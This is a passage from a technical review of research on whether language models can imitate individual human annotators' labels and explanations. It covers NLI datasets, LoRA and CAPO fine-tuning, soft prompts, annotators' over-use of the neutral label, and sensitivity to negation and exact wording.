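The overlap results are useful because they do not depend on how strictly a judge scores. A judge that copied only an expert's tendency to give low scores would lower every score and leave the top half of the list unchanged. The expert's own examples improved the overlap on five of the six criteria, so the models seem to have learned something about which ideas that expert prefers.

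Strictness probably mattered too. One idea applied a patented method for customising software to electronic medical records. The target expert gave it 2 out of 5 for innovativeness. The judge also gave it a 2 and called it a known use when shown that expert's examples, but gave it a 4 when shown other people's.

Experts agreed most consistently on innovativeness, and their own examples gave no advantage there, as one would expect if personal history helps only when people differ. Competitive advantage fits this explanation less well, because experts agreed much less about it and GPT-5 mini still did worse with the expert's own examples. Even GPT-5 mini's best alpha, 0.404, is far too low for reliable imitation. Still, this is good evidence that a history of only nine examples can help because it is the expert's own.

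### Training a separate adapter for each annotator

Fine-tuning gives a model much more practice with one person's answers than a prompt can. The separate adapters that Chen and colleagues trained use a method called LoRA, which adds a small correction to some of the model's large matrices. If *W* is one of these matrices, the corrected version is

*W*′ = *W* + *sBA*

where *s* is a fixed scaling factor, and *B* and *A* are long, narrow matrices with an inner dimension of 32. For a matrix with 2,000 rows and 2,000 columns, the adapter has 128,000 numbers to learn instead of four million. Training took about half an hour per setting on one graphics processor.

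The training minimises

*L* = −Σ log π(*z*ᵢ | *x*ᵢ)

in which *x*ᵢ is an item, *z*ᵢ is the annotator's label and explanation, and π(*z*ᵢ | *x*ᵢ) is the probability that the model would produce exactly that answer. The model writes its answer piece by piece, so the loss is a sum over all the pieces. The label takes up very little of an answer and the explanation takes up most of it. Training therefore rewards the model mainly for predicting the annotator's wording, which may be one reason why it improves recognisability so much.

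With separate adapters, Qwen3-4B's imitation score on VariErr was 0.86, against 0.53 for the best prompt. Its explanations were also much closer to the human ones in style, with an average divergence of 0.08. It matched 64% of the target annotators' labels, compared with 54.5% for the best prompt. Based on the annotators' kappas, two of them would agree on roughly 60% of the items. The fine-tuned model's labels therefore matched its target's about as often as those of another annotator from the same group would.

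### One model for all the annotators

Training a separate adapter for each person becomes impractical with hundreds of annotators. An alternative is to train one adapter on everybody's answers and put the annotator's name in the prompt. Chen and colleagues tried this and found that the model barely distinguished between people. On VariErr, Qwen3-4B's imitation score dropped from 0.86 to 0.31, and Llama's from 0.95 to 0.05. They suggest that the model learned an average way of answering and made little use of the name.

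Sharing one model across the four annotators did not lower label accuracy. The shared Qwen model matched 63.2% of the labels, almost the same as the separate adapters. The shared Llama model matched 57.5%, six points more than its separate adapters, perhaps because it had about four times as much training data. Most of what these models learned about VariErr labels from fine-tuning therefore seems to be common to all four annotators. Separate adapters made the output much more recognisable, but there is little sign that they made the labels more specific to each annotator.

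R2 gives clearer evidence that a model can learn an individual's judgments. Separate adapters reduced the average distance between Llama's scores and the annotators' from 2.05 points to 1.54, although each adapter was trained on only a quarter of the data. For Qwen, the distance fell from 1.62 to 1.48.

Identifying individual annotators can work better when there is more data. *Beyond Demographics* used 147,297 ratings by 2,614 people on five tasks: the intimacy of tweets, the offensiveness of Reddit comments, the politeness of emails, the safety of conversations with chatbots, and sentiment. The researchers fine-tuned Llama 3 8B with four kinds of input: the text alone; the text with the annotator's age, gender, race and education; the text with an identification number for the annotator; and all of these together.

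The traits improved predictions a little on new texts rated by familiar annotators, and the number improved them much more. Adding the traits to the number made no substantial difference. These models produced only a rating, so the improvement cannot come from imitating someone's prose. The number also brought the predicted spread of ratings closer to the real one, especially for texts that people disagreed about. In four of the five tasks, the dataset averaged only 40 to 50 ratings per person.

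Traits gave a small benefit, but it disappeared when the model was tested on annotators it had not seen in training. The benefit was also concentrated among annotators whose combination of traits was unique in the test set. If only one annotator is a Hispanic woman in her early forties with a college degree, that description identifies her, and the model can associate her rating habits with it without learning anything about Hispanic women.

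This is a serious problem for studies that train on demographic descriptions and test on the same people, because a model that remembers individuals can appear to have learned about groups. The result may not hold everywhere, since *Beyond Demographics* notes that Fleisig and colleagues (2023) found the opposite. In their work, demographics improved predictions and identification numbers made them worse.

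Several differences could explain why numbers worked here while names did little on VariErr. The smallest of the five datasets had more than 12,000 ratings, while the shared VariErr model trained on 1,055 answers. Four of the tasks used five-point scales, on which a strict or lenient rater is easier to spot than with three NLI labels. The shared VariErr model also had to learn to write explanations.

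A number means nothing for an annotator who was not in the training data. A shared model can avoid this problem if it receives the person's past answers instead. *Opt-ICL at LeWiDi-2025* (2025) takes this approach. It first trains Gemma 3 12B on a collection of datasets in which answers vary, then fine-tunes it on each competition dataset with examples from each annotator in the prompt. When the model predicts a new label, the prompt again includes as many of that annotator's examples as will fit, about 29 for VariErr and 35 for the paraphrase task. The training teaches the model to use an annotator's history, much as Sorensen and colleagues taught their decoder to use a profile.

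### Cross-annotator preference optimisation

Ordinary fine-tuning shows the model what an annotator wrote, but not how it differs from what others wrote about the same item. Chen and colleagues supply this contrast in their second stage of training, cross-annotator preference optimisation, or CAPO. In each pair of answers to the same item, *z*⁺ is the target annotator's and *z*⁻ is someone else's. The model starts from the target's fine-tuned adapter, and a frozen copy of that version serves as a reference. For any answer *z*, the change since the start of this stage is

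*r*(*z*) = log π(*z* | *x*) − log π₀(*z* | *x*)

where π₀ is the frozen copy. The loss for a pair is

*L* = −log σ(β[*r*(*z*⁺) − *r*(*z*⁻)])

with σ(*t*) = 1/(1 + *e*⁻ᵗ) and β = 0.1. At the start, both changes are zero and the loss is log 2, or about 0.693. If the model then makes the target's answer twice as probable and the other answer half as probable, the difference in brackets becomes 1.39 and the loss falls to about 0.626. Training therefore rewards the model for widening the gap between the two answers.

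If the answers in a pair had different labels, the model could widen the gap simply by favouring the label that the target uses most. The main VariErr experiment therefore used only pairs in which both answers had the same label, 425 for each annotator. When two people both chose neutral, for instance, the model had to learn how their reasons or wording differed. Two annotators rarely give the same score on R2's 11-point scale, so the researchers accepted pairs with scores up to one point apart.

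This stage made the output slightly more recognisable. On VariErr, the imitation score rose from 0.86 to 0.89 for Qwen3-4B and from 0.95 to 0.96 for Llama, but the uncertainty is larger than either gain. The improvement was more reliable on R2. Label accuracy hardly changed on either dataset. This is unsurprising for VariErr, since same-label pairs don't directly show which label to choose.

When the researchers allowed pairs with different labels, Qwen became easier to recognise as the intended annotator, and its imitation score on VariErr rose further, to 0.96. But it agreed with that annotator's labels less often, with accuracy falling from 63% to 57.5%. Llama's imitation score rose to 1.01, slightly above the human level, with almost no change in accuracy. Anyone choosing a training method by imitation score alone would have picked these versions, despite Qwen's lower accuracy.

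One example shows what the contrast can add. The premise is "I guess history repeats itself, Jane", and the hypothesis is that the speaker truly thinks the prior situation shows that history repeats itself. The annotator objected that the context doesn't specify what shows this. After ordinary fine-tuning, the model's answer was that both texts suggest history repeats itself. After the second stage, its answer was "The context doesn't mention what the speaker truly thinks." This objection is similar to the annotator's, though it concerns a different missing detail.

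Human readers confirmed the improvement only weakly. Two people judged whether each explanation was plausible for the annotator it was meant to imitate, each making 200 decisions per method. The first accepted 91 explanations from CAPO, 87 from ordinary fine-tuning and 54 from prompting. The second accepted 92, 91 and 90. Both ranked the methods in the same order, but the second reader's totals were almost equal. Each reader rejected more than half of the explanations from the best method.

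### Soft prompts for judges

Soft prompt tuning changes even less of the model than an adapter does. A model turns each word or part of a word in its prompt into a vector, a list of numbers. The method places some extra vectors in front of these and trains only the extra ones, so the model receives

(*p*₁, …, *p*ₘ, *e*₁, …, *e*ₙ)

where the *e*'s come from the written prompt and the *p*'s are learned. The learned vectors need not correspond to any words, so unlike a written profile, a person cannot read them. A researcher could store one small set of vectors per annotator and use them all with the same model.

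In *Parameter-Efficient Adaptation of LLM Judges to Human Annotation Policy*, Janusko, Kleinkop and colleagues (2026) tested the method on ratings of chatbot replies for bias, toxicity and personalization. They trained 32 vectors at a time for Qwen 3.5 and Llama models with 0.8 to 9 billion parameters. Qwen 3.5 0.8B's agreement with the human toxicity ratings, measured by Krippendorff's alpha, rose from −0.75 to 0.74. The tuned Qwen 3.5 9B agreed with the human ratings more closely than GPT-5.4 mini and GPT-5.6 Terra did on all three criteria, though the GPT models were not tuned.

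The human rating in this experiment was the rounded average of three annotators, and Janusko and colleagues state that they did not try to model individuals. Tuning therefore improved the models without teaching them about any particular annotator. On a toxicity scale where 5 means not toxic at all, the smallest Qwen model gave most replies a 1 or 2 before tuning, while people mostly gave them a 4 or 5. Correcting such an error would bring the model's scores closer to those of almost any annotator.

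Tuning the same model on one person's ratings would probably raise its agreement with that person for the same reason. Comparing the tuned model with the untuned one would greatly exaggerate how much it had learned about the individual. A model tuned on everyone's ratings, like the shared adapter for VariErr, is a much fairer comparison.

It is also unclear whether soft prompts could work with one annotator's data. Janusko and colleagues had 9,615 replies to train on, while each VariErr annotator provided fewer than 300 answers.

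## Over-use of the neutral label

Many neutral labels are correct. One VariErr item has the premise "He's a bad lot" and the hypothesis "He's a dishonest person." An annotator explained that "Bad people can be both honest and dishonest", which is a good reason to choose neutral. Someone who labelled a hundred items like this could choose neutral almost every time without having an unusual habit.

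"Over-use" therefore needs a standard of comparison. Disputed items have no agreed answer key, so the most practical standard is what other annotators did with the same items. If *n*ⱼ is the proportion of annotator *j*'s labels that are neutral, then

excess = *n*ⱼ − (average *n* of the other annotators)

Based on the label shares given earlier, Annotator 2 in VariErr uses the neutral label about 8 percentage points more than the other annotators, while Annotator 3 uses it about 11 points less. In LiveNLI, w7 uses it 23 points more than the others. A faithful model should reproduce these differences.

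This definition can't detect a tendency that the whole group shares. More than half of all VariErr labels are neutral, which may be because the items really are that open or because four annotators with similar training are all cautious.

### What a neutral label can mean

An annotator may choose the same neutral label when the text leaves the matter open, when they are unsure how to answer, or when they lean one way but avoid committing themselves.

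The "bad lot" item is open in the first sense, and most careful readers would probably agree about it. A model that is good at NLI can label such items correctly without any information about the annotator.

An unsure annotator, by contrast, may not understand a garbled hypothesis or may not know how much the guidelines let them assume. Their label could easily change if they saw the item again. Qwen3-4B's profile of Annotator 0 lists "I am asking myself" among their expressions, which suggests some hesitation of this kind.

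An annotator who avoids committing has a view but doesn't express it in the label. A reader of the wax models item, for example, might believe the crowds are likely and still choose neutral. This is the clearest case of a habit, since the same caution can affect many items that other people would label entailment or contradiction. Chen and colleagues describe Annotator 1 as someone who "withholds commitment when a specific detail is not stated".

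The explanations don't always show why an annotator chose the neutral label. Annotator 1 wrote "It is not clear whether the speaker wants the taxes to be lower", and Annotator 2 wrote "We do not know how often a Global Expo is held." Either sentence could come from someone who thinks the text leaves the question open, someone who feels unsure, or someone who prefers not to guess.

The answer options have some effect on how often annotators choose neutral. In LiveNLI, Jiang and colleagues worded the neutral option as "either true or false", which describes the statement and not the annotator's state of mind. VariErr gave unsure annotators a separate "I don't know" option, although some may have preferred neutral because it admits less ignorance. The VariErr annotators later upheld 94% of their own neutral labels, but this doesn't show that the texts left the question open. A cautious label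 is easy to defend because overturning it requires an argument that the text settles the question.

### From the reason to the label

Two annotators can notice the same gap in a text and still choose different labels, because they differ in how they habitually get from a reason to a label. In an example from Hong and colleagues, both annotators' explanations point to information missing from the premise, but one chose neutral and the other chose contradiction. The first treats the gap as leaving the question open, while the second treats it as a reason to reject the hypothesis. Someone might reject the hypothesis if they expect the premise to mention anything so important.

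That step usually results in a neutral label in VariErr, LiveNLI and e-SNLI (an older collection of explained NLI labels). By contrast, explanations that rely on world knowledge are spread fairly evenly across the three labels.

The example is not isolated. Hong and colleagues measured how much the categories of annotators' reasons overlapped, on a scale from 0 to 1. In VariErr, the average overlap was 0.76 when all four annotators chose the same label and 0.56 when they split two against two. In LiveNLI, the corresponding averages were almost the same, at 0.62 and 0.60.

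A two-against-two split still contains some agreement, because two of the six possible pairs of annotators chose the same label. Suppose those two pairs overlapped by 0.76, as on the unanimous VariErr items. The other four pairs, who chose different labels, would then have an average overlap of

(6 × 0.56 − 2 × 0.76) / 4 = 0.46

Some of this overlap is due to chance, since a few broad categories cover most explanations. But the overlap suggests that people who disagree about the label often give the same kind of reason. A model that has learned to mention missing information as often as an annotator does may still fail to predict which label that person would choose.

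### Neutral in the model-written profiles

A behavioural profile could describe this step directly, for example by stating that an annotator chooses neutral when a detail is missing from the premise, unless the premise would surely have mentioned it. The profiles that Chen and colleagues obtained from two small models are much less specific. The table compares their main statements about neutral with the annotators' actual use of the label.

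| Annotator | Neutral labels | Qwen3-4B's profile | Llama-3.2-3B's profile |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 52% | Default when information is missing, ambiguous or unrelated | Used when the context is unclear or gives too little information |
| 1 | 56% | Default when the meaning is ambiguous or incomplete, or needs inference beyond the text | Often used even "when the context suggests a stronger stance" |
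| 2 | 59% | Default when there is uncertainty, missing context or more than one reading | Used when the texts are ambiguous or lack clear implications |
| 3 | 44% | Preferred when information is missing, ambiguous or insufficient | Used when the context is unclear or the annotator is unsure |

Qwen's profiles make neutral the default for all four annotators, including Annotator 3, who used it least. According to the profile, Annotator 3 "strongly avoids over-entailment or over-contradiction", yet this person had the highest share of both entailment and contradiction labels. The profile of Annotator 2, who used neutral most, starts with a strong preference for contradiction when the texts conflict. It then adds a preference for entailment when an inference is plausible, although Annotator 2 chose entailment least often. These two profiles would give a model little reason to choose neutral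 more often for Annotator 2 than for Annotator 3.

Llama's profiles differ more from one another. Only Annotator 1's profile in the table describes over-use, because this person chooses neutral when the text supports a firmer answer. The profile fits someone who avoids committing, and it agrees with what Chen and colleagues concluded from reading the explanations. Annotator 3's profile combines two different reasons for the label, unclear texts and an unsure annotator.

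Each profile is based on only 50 sampled annotations, so it could describe the sample accurately but not the person. In random samples of this size, chance could easily hide the small difference between Annotators 0 and 1. Chance is an unlikely explanation for missing the larger difference between Annotators 2 and 3, because Annotator 3 would have at least as many neutral labels as Annotator 2 less than one time in ten.

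The profiles' wording is probably a bigger problem. Chen and colleagues asked for each annotator's "label/score bias", but no VariErr profile contains a count. The word "default" could describe someone who chooses neutral 44% or 59% of the time. A sentence such as "This annotator chose neutral for 22 of 50 items" would be easy to add and at least preserve the difference.

Chen and colleagues report label accuracy and several measures of recognisability, but not how often each model chose neutral when it imitated each annotator. That figure would be decisive, and it would take little work to calculate because the paper's code repository, MaiNLP's *CAPO*, includes the outputs.

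The published accuracy does allow a rough inference about Llama. Given only an annotator's name, it matched 31.5% of the labels. Let *e*, *n* and *c* be the proportions of entailment, neutral and contradiction among its own answers. If it had ignored the texts, its expected accuracy would have been

0.28*e* + 0.53*n* + 0.19*c*

where the three numbers are the annotators' average label shares. Neutral answers are the most likely to match. If Llama did at least as well as this, *n* can't have been above about 37%, even if all its other answers were contradictions. The annotators chose neutral 53% of the time. Unless the test items were unusual, Llama probably under-used neutral before it had any information about the person.

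### What models choose without a persona

Any imitation starts from the model's own labelling tendency. If a model rarely chooses neutral, a prompt has to make it do so much more often to match someone like Annotator 2. After a small increase, the model may still give a different label to most of the items that person labelled neutral.

In *Label and Explanation Variation in LLM-Based Annotation*, Kulmizev, Lombart and colleagues (2026) gave models the exact NLI instructions that human annotators had received, with no examples. They treated each generated answer as if from a separate participant. To vary the answers, they changed the generation settings, used models of different sizes from the same family, or pooled answers from different models.

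Groups of models could produce label distributions similar to those of people, but they made distinctive judgments and their patterns of disagreement were different. An ensemble could therefore choose neutral about as often as a group of people, but for different items. The similarity is also weak evidence about any single model, because one that over-uses neutral can offset another that avoids it. The models' explanations were longer than people's and much less varied in style.

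Training models to reason may make them worse at recognising when people will disagree. Ni, Fan and colleagues (2025), in *Can Reasoning Help Large Language Models Capture Human Annotator Disagreement?*, tested this in 60 set-ups across three tasks. They varied the kind of reasoning, the size of the model, the way it expressed a distribution of labels and the method used to steer it. Predictions of disagreement were worse when models had learned to reason through reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, which rewards answers that a program can check. Asking models trained on human feedback to reason step by step improved their predictions.

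One possible explanation is that training on checkable problems teaches a model to settle on one answer. That might also discourage neutral labels, but Ni and colleagues' result doesn't establish this, because predicting disagreement and choosing neutral are different tasks. Annotators can disagree sharply without anyone choosing neutral, for example if half choose entailment and half choose contradiction, and they agree completely if everyone chooses neutral.

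The most direct measurements come from preference judgments, in which an annotator compares two replies to the same conversation. *PERSONAJUDGE* (He, Qi and colleagues, 2026) asked people which reply was more helpful or more harmless, with neutral as an equally valid answer. People chose neutral in 43.9% of the harmlessness comparisons and 31.1% of the helpfulness comparisons. The table shows how often four models chose neutral, first with no information about the annotator and then with examples of that person's judgments.

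| Model | Harmlessness, no examples | Harmlessness, with examples | Helpfulness, no examples | Helpfulness, with examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 1.8% | 15.5% | 0.1% | 12.5% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 2.3% | 12.6% | 2.2% | 10.8% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 0.9% | 20.3% | 0.7% | 15.2% |
| Nova Premier | 1.0% | 10.3% | 4.0% | 11.4% |

Without examples, the models hardly ever chose neutral. This may be partly because the prompt defined "no preference" as the two replies being "equally harmless" or "equally helpful". Two different replies are rarely strictly equal, but a person may choose neutral when the difference seems too small to matter.

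All four models date from 2024 or 2025, and newer ones may behave differently. The neutral label also has a different meaning here than in NLI. But the gap between these models and people is too large to ignore, and it is in the same direction as the estimate for Llama.

### Simulating people who often choose neutral

He and colleagues studied what information helps a model predict one person's judgments. They recruited 32 professional annotators for two tasks. Twenty-one people worked on each task, including ten who did both, and each person judged 100 pairs of replies per task, for a total of 4,200 judgments.

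The researchers recorded how annotators used the interface, including their clicks, scrolling and pauses. The annotators then watched a replay of their actions and explained their decisions aloud. A judgment took just under a minute, and the explanation took about five minutes more.

For each person, He and colleagues drew examples from 40 of the judgments and tested the models on the other 60. Each prompt contained one, two, four or eight examples. The table gives the average percentage of judgments that the four models predicted correctly.

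| Information about the annotator | Harmlessness | Helpfulness |
|---|---|---|
| None | 45.2% | 49.6% |
| Judgments | 48.9% | 50.1% |
| Judgments and interface data | 45.7% | 49.2% |
| Judgments and spoken reasons | 50.5% | 53.7% |
| All three | 46.9% | 51.0% |

The reasons helped most, while the interface data made predictions worse. A model can learn directly from a spoken reason why a small difference didn't matter to someone, but a long pause could mean doubt, care or distraction. He and colleagues note that a summary of the interface data, such as how often someone reread a reply, might work better than a list of raw events.

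The researchers recommended using Claude 3.5 Sonnet with eight examples and the annotator's reasons. This set-up predicted 58.1% of the harmlessness judgments, 9.9 points more than the same model without examples, and 55.8% of the helpfulness judgments, a gain of 5.8 points. These gains are larger than the average because the researchers selected this set-up from the 64 they tested.

The annotator's own examples contained information specific to that annotator. Replacing them with another annotator's examples lowered average accuracy by 2.8 points on harmlessness and 4.4 points on helpfulness. On harmlessness, the replacement made no difference with one example but lowered accuracy by about four points with eight.

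However, the models did not clearly beat a rule that always gave a person's most common label. On items where at least two of the three annotators agreed, the rule was right 50.2% of the time on harmlessness, and the models averaged 49.0%. The models did better on helpfulness, with 52.7% against the rule's 46.4%, but He and colleagues found no significant advantage on either task.

The models did learn something about individual annotators that the rule could not. When an annotator disagreed with the majority, the models predicted that annotator's label about 36% of the time. When the models also departed from the majority label on these items, they chose the annotator's label 62% to 63% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing between the two remaining labels.

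The prompts made it hard for the models to learn how often a person chose neutral. Each model first had to decide whether the person had a preference and then, if so, which reply they preferred. For the first decision, He and colleagues balanced the examples between neutral judgments and preferences whenever they could. About half the examples would therefore be neutral whether the person chose neutral for 20% of pairs or 80%. The examples could show which pairs a person found too close to call, but not how often this happened. Even with so many neutral examples, the models chose neutral no more than about a fifth of the time, so they seem to have been biased against the label.

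This reluctance helps explain why frequent users of neutral were the hardest to simulate on helpfulness. The correlation between a person's share of neutral judgments and the models' accuracy was −0.89. Suppose a model chooses neutral for 12 of 100 pairs. If the annotator chose neutral for 70, the model can match at most 12 of those and the 30 preferences, or 42 judgments in all. If the annotator chose neutral for only 10, the model could match up to 98. The models' habit of avoiding neutral may therefore contribute more to the difficulty than the people themselves do.

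On harmlessness, the correlation was much weaker, at −0.27. Results for two annotators suggest why. Without examples, the models matched only 5% to 18% of one person's harmlessness judgments. Since the models almost always stated a preference, this person almost certainly chose neutral most of the time. With examples, the models' average accuracy for this person rose to 53%. For the other annotator, accuracy fell from 60–65% without examples to an average of 52% with them. This person can't have chosen neutral for much more than a third of the pairs, because the models matched at least 60% of their judgments while almost never choosing neutral.

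A general shift towards neutral would produce this pattern, because it would make people who use the label often easier to simulate and those who don't harder. The comparison with other people's examples shows that the shift was not the whole effect, but there were large losses for some annotators despite the average gain. People who often disagreed with the majority were also harder to simulate on both tasks, even after the researchers allowed for their use of neutral.

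The ten people who did both tasks provide the best evidence that choosing neutral is a lasting habit. Those who chose it often for harmlessness also tended to choose it often for helpfulness (correlation 0.73). The two tasks used different conversations and asked different questions, so an unusual set of texts probably doesn't explain the correlation. But with only ten people, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.18 to 0.93. Both tasks also used the same three answer options, so the habit might not carry over to NLI.

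The models' accuracy in predicting a person on one task correlated only weakly (0.18) with their accuracy for that person on the other. He and colleagues add that neutral judgments probably come from several decision processes, which they did not separate. Their recordings could help distinguish these processes, because people thinking aloud may reveal whether they found the replies equal, found the choice too difficult or preferred not to choose.

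## Sensitivity to negation and to exact wording

In research on NLI, "sensitivity to negation" can mean three things:

1. An annotator labels an item differently because it contains a word such as "not" or "nobody".
2. An annotator often writes negative phrases in explanations, such as "No info about the murder."
3. In a dataset, most hypotheses that contain negation words are contradictions.

An annotator's reactions to an item and the phrases in their explanations can both be labelling habits. The pattern in the dataset comes from how other people wrote the hypotheses, so it is not a habit of the annotators.

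### Why negation predicts contradiction

Gururangan, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2018), in *Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Data*, traced the pattern to the instructions for two large datasets, SNLI and MNLI. Crowdworkers received a premise and wrote three hypotheses: one definitely true, one that might be true and one definitely not true. Adding "not" is a quick way to write the false one, as in "A woman is not taking money for any of her sticks", written for a premise about a woman selling bamboo sticks.

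These shortcuts left so many clues that a simple classifier could label 67% of SNLI and about 53% of MNLI correctly without seeing the premise. Always choosing the most common label would be right for about 35%. "Nobody", "no", "never" and "nothing" were strong signs of contradiction but not very frequent. None of the five words most typical of MNLI contradictions appeared in more than 7.6% of them.

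Román Jaimes (2025), in *Mitigating Spurious Correlations in NLI via LLM-Synthesized Counterfactuals and Dynamic Balanced Sampling*, looked for the two-word phrases in SNLI that best predict each label. The score for a phrase *w* and a label *l* was

log(count(*w*, *l*)) × log(*P*(*l* | *w*) / *P*(*l*))

The first factor is larger for phrases that occur often with the label, and the logarithm keeps very common phrases such as "in the" from dominating. The second compares how often the label occurs with the phrase to how often the label occurs overall. "Nobody is" appears 1,784 times, always in a contradiction, and contradictions make up about a third of the dataset. Its score is about 7.49 × 1.10, or a little over 8, the highest for any phrase. "Nobody has" appears 340 times, also only in contradictions, and 93% of the hypotheses with "no one" are contradictions. "Is sleeping" also scores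 highly, because sleep rules out almost anything else a person in a photograph might be doing.

*MedNLI Is Not Immune* (Herlihy and Rudinger, 2021) found similar patterns in the work of experts, using a dataset that physicians had annotated, with premises from clinical notes. The dataset's contradictions often negated the premise outright or simply said that the patient was healthy.

The VariErr and LiveNLI annotators labelled MNLI hypotheses that other people had written. If one of them labels most hypotheses containing "never" as contradictions, it is probably because those hypotheses do contradict their premises. A model could learn the same association from any annotator's labels, so predicting these labels correctly would not be evidence that it imitates a particular annotator.

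Gururangan and colleagues point out that deleting the contradictions containing "no" would create a new clue, because the word would then appear mostly in neutral and entailment items. Román Jaimes instead kept each hypothesis and had a language model change the premise until the label changed. For example, "Nobody is in a pool" contradicts a premise about a boy in a large pool but would follow from one about a drained pool behind a locked gate. After training on such pairs, a small classifier labelled both versions correctly 81% of the time, up from 63.5%. Similar pairs could show whether an annotator reacts to the word "nobody" or to the meaning of the sentence.

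### Reactions to negation in an item

Negating a hypothesis should logically turn entailment into contradiction and contradiction into entailment, and leave neutral unchanged. An annotator who thinks the premise about the wax models leaves the number of visitors open should choose neutral for both the hypothesis and its negation, "Thousands of people do not come to see the wax models." An annotator who expects crowds at a museum should switch from entailment to contradiction.

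Someone with a habit of treating "not" as a sign of contradiction would depart from this rule. They might switch from neutral to contradiction, or stay with contradiction when the negated hypothesis is true. Existing datasets rarely contain both versions of a hypothesis, but a rougher measure is possible. Let *c*ⱼ(neg) be the proportion of hypotheses with negation that annotator *j* labels as contradictions, and *c*ⱼ(plain) the proportion for the rest. The annotator's excess sensitivity is then

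[*c*ⱼ(neg) − *c*ⱼ(plain)] − (average of the same difference for the other annotators)

Subtracting *c*ⱼ(plain) matters for someone like VariErr's Annotator 3, who chose contradiction more than anyone else and could have the highest raw count even if negation had no effect. Comparing annotators on the same items removes most of the pattern that the writers created.

A model can reproduce such a habit only if it takes the negation into account, and current models often don't. Yoon, Lim and colleagues (2026), in *How Do LLMs Change Predictions Under Negation?*, gave eight models pairs of questions such as "What is the capital of Spain?" and "What is not the capital of Spain?" The negated questions used "not", "n't", "never" or "by no means". When a model answered the original question correctly, it gave the same answer to the negated question in 37% to 71% of cases, depending on the model. The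 rate was 52% for GPT-5.6 Luna and about 40% for Claude Sonnet 5.

Models repeated the original answer more often when they were more confident of it. Yoon and colleagues studied the internal workings of four of the open models to find out why. Negation weakened the original answer and strengthened a favoured alternative of the same type, such as "Paris". If the original answer had too much support, the model gave it anyway. Psychological research suggests that people instead recall the original meaning first and then use it to work out what to exclude.

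These questions are stranger than most NLI items, and the models had to produce an answer instead of choosing among three labels, so the failure rates may not apply to NLI. But if a model misses a "not" because it is confident of its first answer, it will probably miss it whichever annotator it is told to imitate. Its labels for a careful annotator would then be as insensitive to negation as its labels for a careless one.

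The form of the negation may matter too. *Benchmarking LLM Competence on Logical Inference over Probability Operators* (2026) distinguishes "not" from prefixes such as "un-" and "in-". It also cites an audit by Elkins and Chun (2026) in which open-source models endorsed prohibited actions 77% of the time under simple negation and 100% under compound negation. An annotator test that used only "not" could therefore miss differences that appear with "unlikely" or with two negations in one sentence.

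### Negative phrases in explanations

Negations in explanations are easy to count, but the count also reflects how often an annotator chooses neutral, because neutral explanations often contain a negation, as in "The context does not say anything about lepers".

Suppose annotators use a negation in a proportion *a* of their neutral explanations and *b* of the others, and that *n* is the neutral share. The overall proportion with a negation is

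*na* + (1 − *n*)*b*

Suppose all annotators use a negation in 80% of their explanations for neutral labels (*a* = 0.8) and 30% of their explanations for other labels (*b* = 0.3), so nobody has a personal habit. Annotator 2, with 59% neutral labels, would use a negation in 59.5% of explanations, and Annotator 3, with 44%, in 52%. The difference of 7.5 percentage points would come entirely from their labels. A model that learned to choose neutral more often for Annotator 2 would also seem to have learned how Annotator 2 writes.

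The confound could also hide a real habit. Annotator 2 sometimes justified a label by listing possibilities instead of pointing out missing information, as in "The man could be grabbed by Jon, but also could slip from him", which contains no negation. Annotator 3 sometimes wrote only "Irrelevant." Either person could use fewer negative phrases than their share of neutral labels would suggest.

Chen and colleagues measure negation by checking whether an explanation contains "not", "no", "never", "neither" or "nor". The check counts "It is not clear" but misses "It is unclear", which means the same. It also can't distinguish "No info about the murder", where "no" reports missing information, from "No, the rules were issued as interim rules", where "no" rejects the hypothesis. Qwen3-4B picked out the latter phrase as typical of Annotator 2.

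Chen and colleagues' chart of the four annotators rescales each feature so that the lowest value becomes 0 and the highest becomes 1, which hides how large the differences are. The most useful figures would be *a* and *b* for each annotator, but they leave that comparison within labels for later work.

Chen and colleagues removed the influence of visible markers, including negation, without lowering their classifier's accuracy, so negative phrases are at least not the main thing that makes the annotators recognisable.

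### What the profiles contain about negation and precision

The profiles written by Qwen3-4B mix up how annotators react to negation in an item with how they use it in their explanations. Annotator 1's profile reserves the contradiction label for items where "explicit negation or factual incompatibility exists", while the profiles of Annotators 0 and 3 mention "explicit negation" under explanation style. A model that took Annotator 1's profile literally might label any hypothesis containing "not" as a contradiction. This would be wrong for a pair such as "cannot be outlawed" and "cannot be made illegal", an example from Annotator 3's profile, because the two phrases mean the same thing.

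Sensitivity to exact wording is a separate habit. An annotator has it if changing a single near-synonym or qualifier changes their label but would not change other annotators' labels. Replacing "also" with "only", or "regional" with "national", can change what a sentence claims. The table shows how the two small models described each VariErr annotator's sensitivity to wording.

| Annotator | Qwen3-4B's profile | Llama-3.2-3B's profile |
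|---|---|---|
| 0 | Very strict on "semantic precision", as with "national" and "regional" | "Quite strict", especially about contradiction and entailment |
| 1 | Highly strict, but may accept "wallop" for "hit with spoon" | Cautious, with a focus on "literal meaning" |
| 2 | Highly strict, with contradiction for "national" and "regional" | Lenient with ambiguous texts, stricter when they exclude each other |
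| 3 | Very strict, with "high sensitivity to word precision", as with "only" and "also" | Lenient, but sometimes "overly literal" |

Qwen describes all four annotators as strict, so its profiles give a model little basis for treating a changed word differently for each of them. The profiles of Annotators 0 and 2 even use the same example, "national" versus "regional", probably because both samples included the same item. The example is also poor evidence of unusual strictness, because the two words are not near-synonyms and most careful readers would notice the difference.

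The two models' profiles differ most for Annotator 3, whom Qwen describes as very strict and Llama as lenient. Both runs used the same sample size and random seed, so the models presumably received the same 50 annotations. At least one description must be misleading, unless "strict" refers to different things in the two profiles. Chen and colleagues' own descriptions of the four annotators do not mention precision about single words.

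There are better signs of the habit in the paraphrase dataset R2, which had different annotators. One annotator noted that two questions shared the phrase "sleep cycle" and that the difference between "fix" and "calculate" "can be neglected". Another wrote that different keywords, here the names of two websites, "can lead to entirely different answers". These comments concern different items, and the website names are not near-synonyms, but the comments do show that annotators consider whether a changed word matters and sometimes decide that it doesn't.

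### Whether models share people's reactions to wording

Survey researchers have studied the effects of small wording changes for decades, though usually on a whole population. In a classic example, people are less willing to say that something should be "forbidden" than that it should be "not allowed", even though the two have the same practical result.

Tjuatja, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Do LLMs exhibit human-like response biases?*, tested nine models on this and four other known effects. They sampled 50 answers to each version of a question. For the 40 pairs about allowing and forbidding, they took the share of "no" answers to "Is this acceptable?" or a similar question and subtracted the share of "yes" answers to "Should this be forbidden?" A positive result matches the human tendency.

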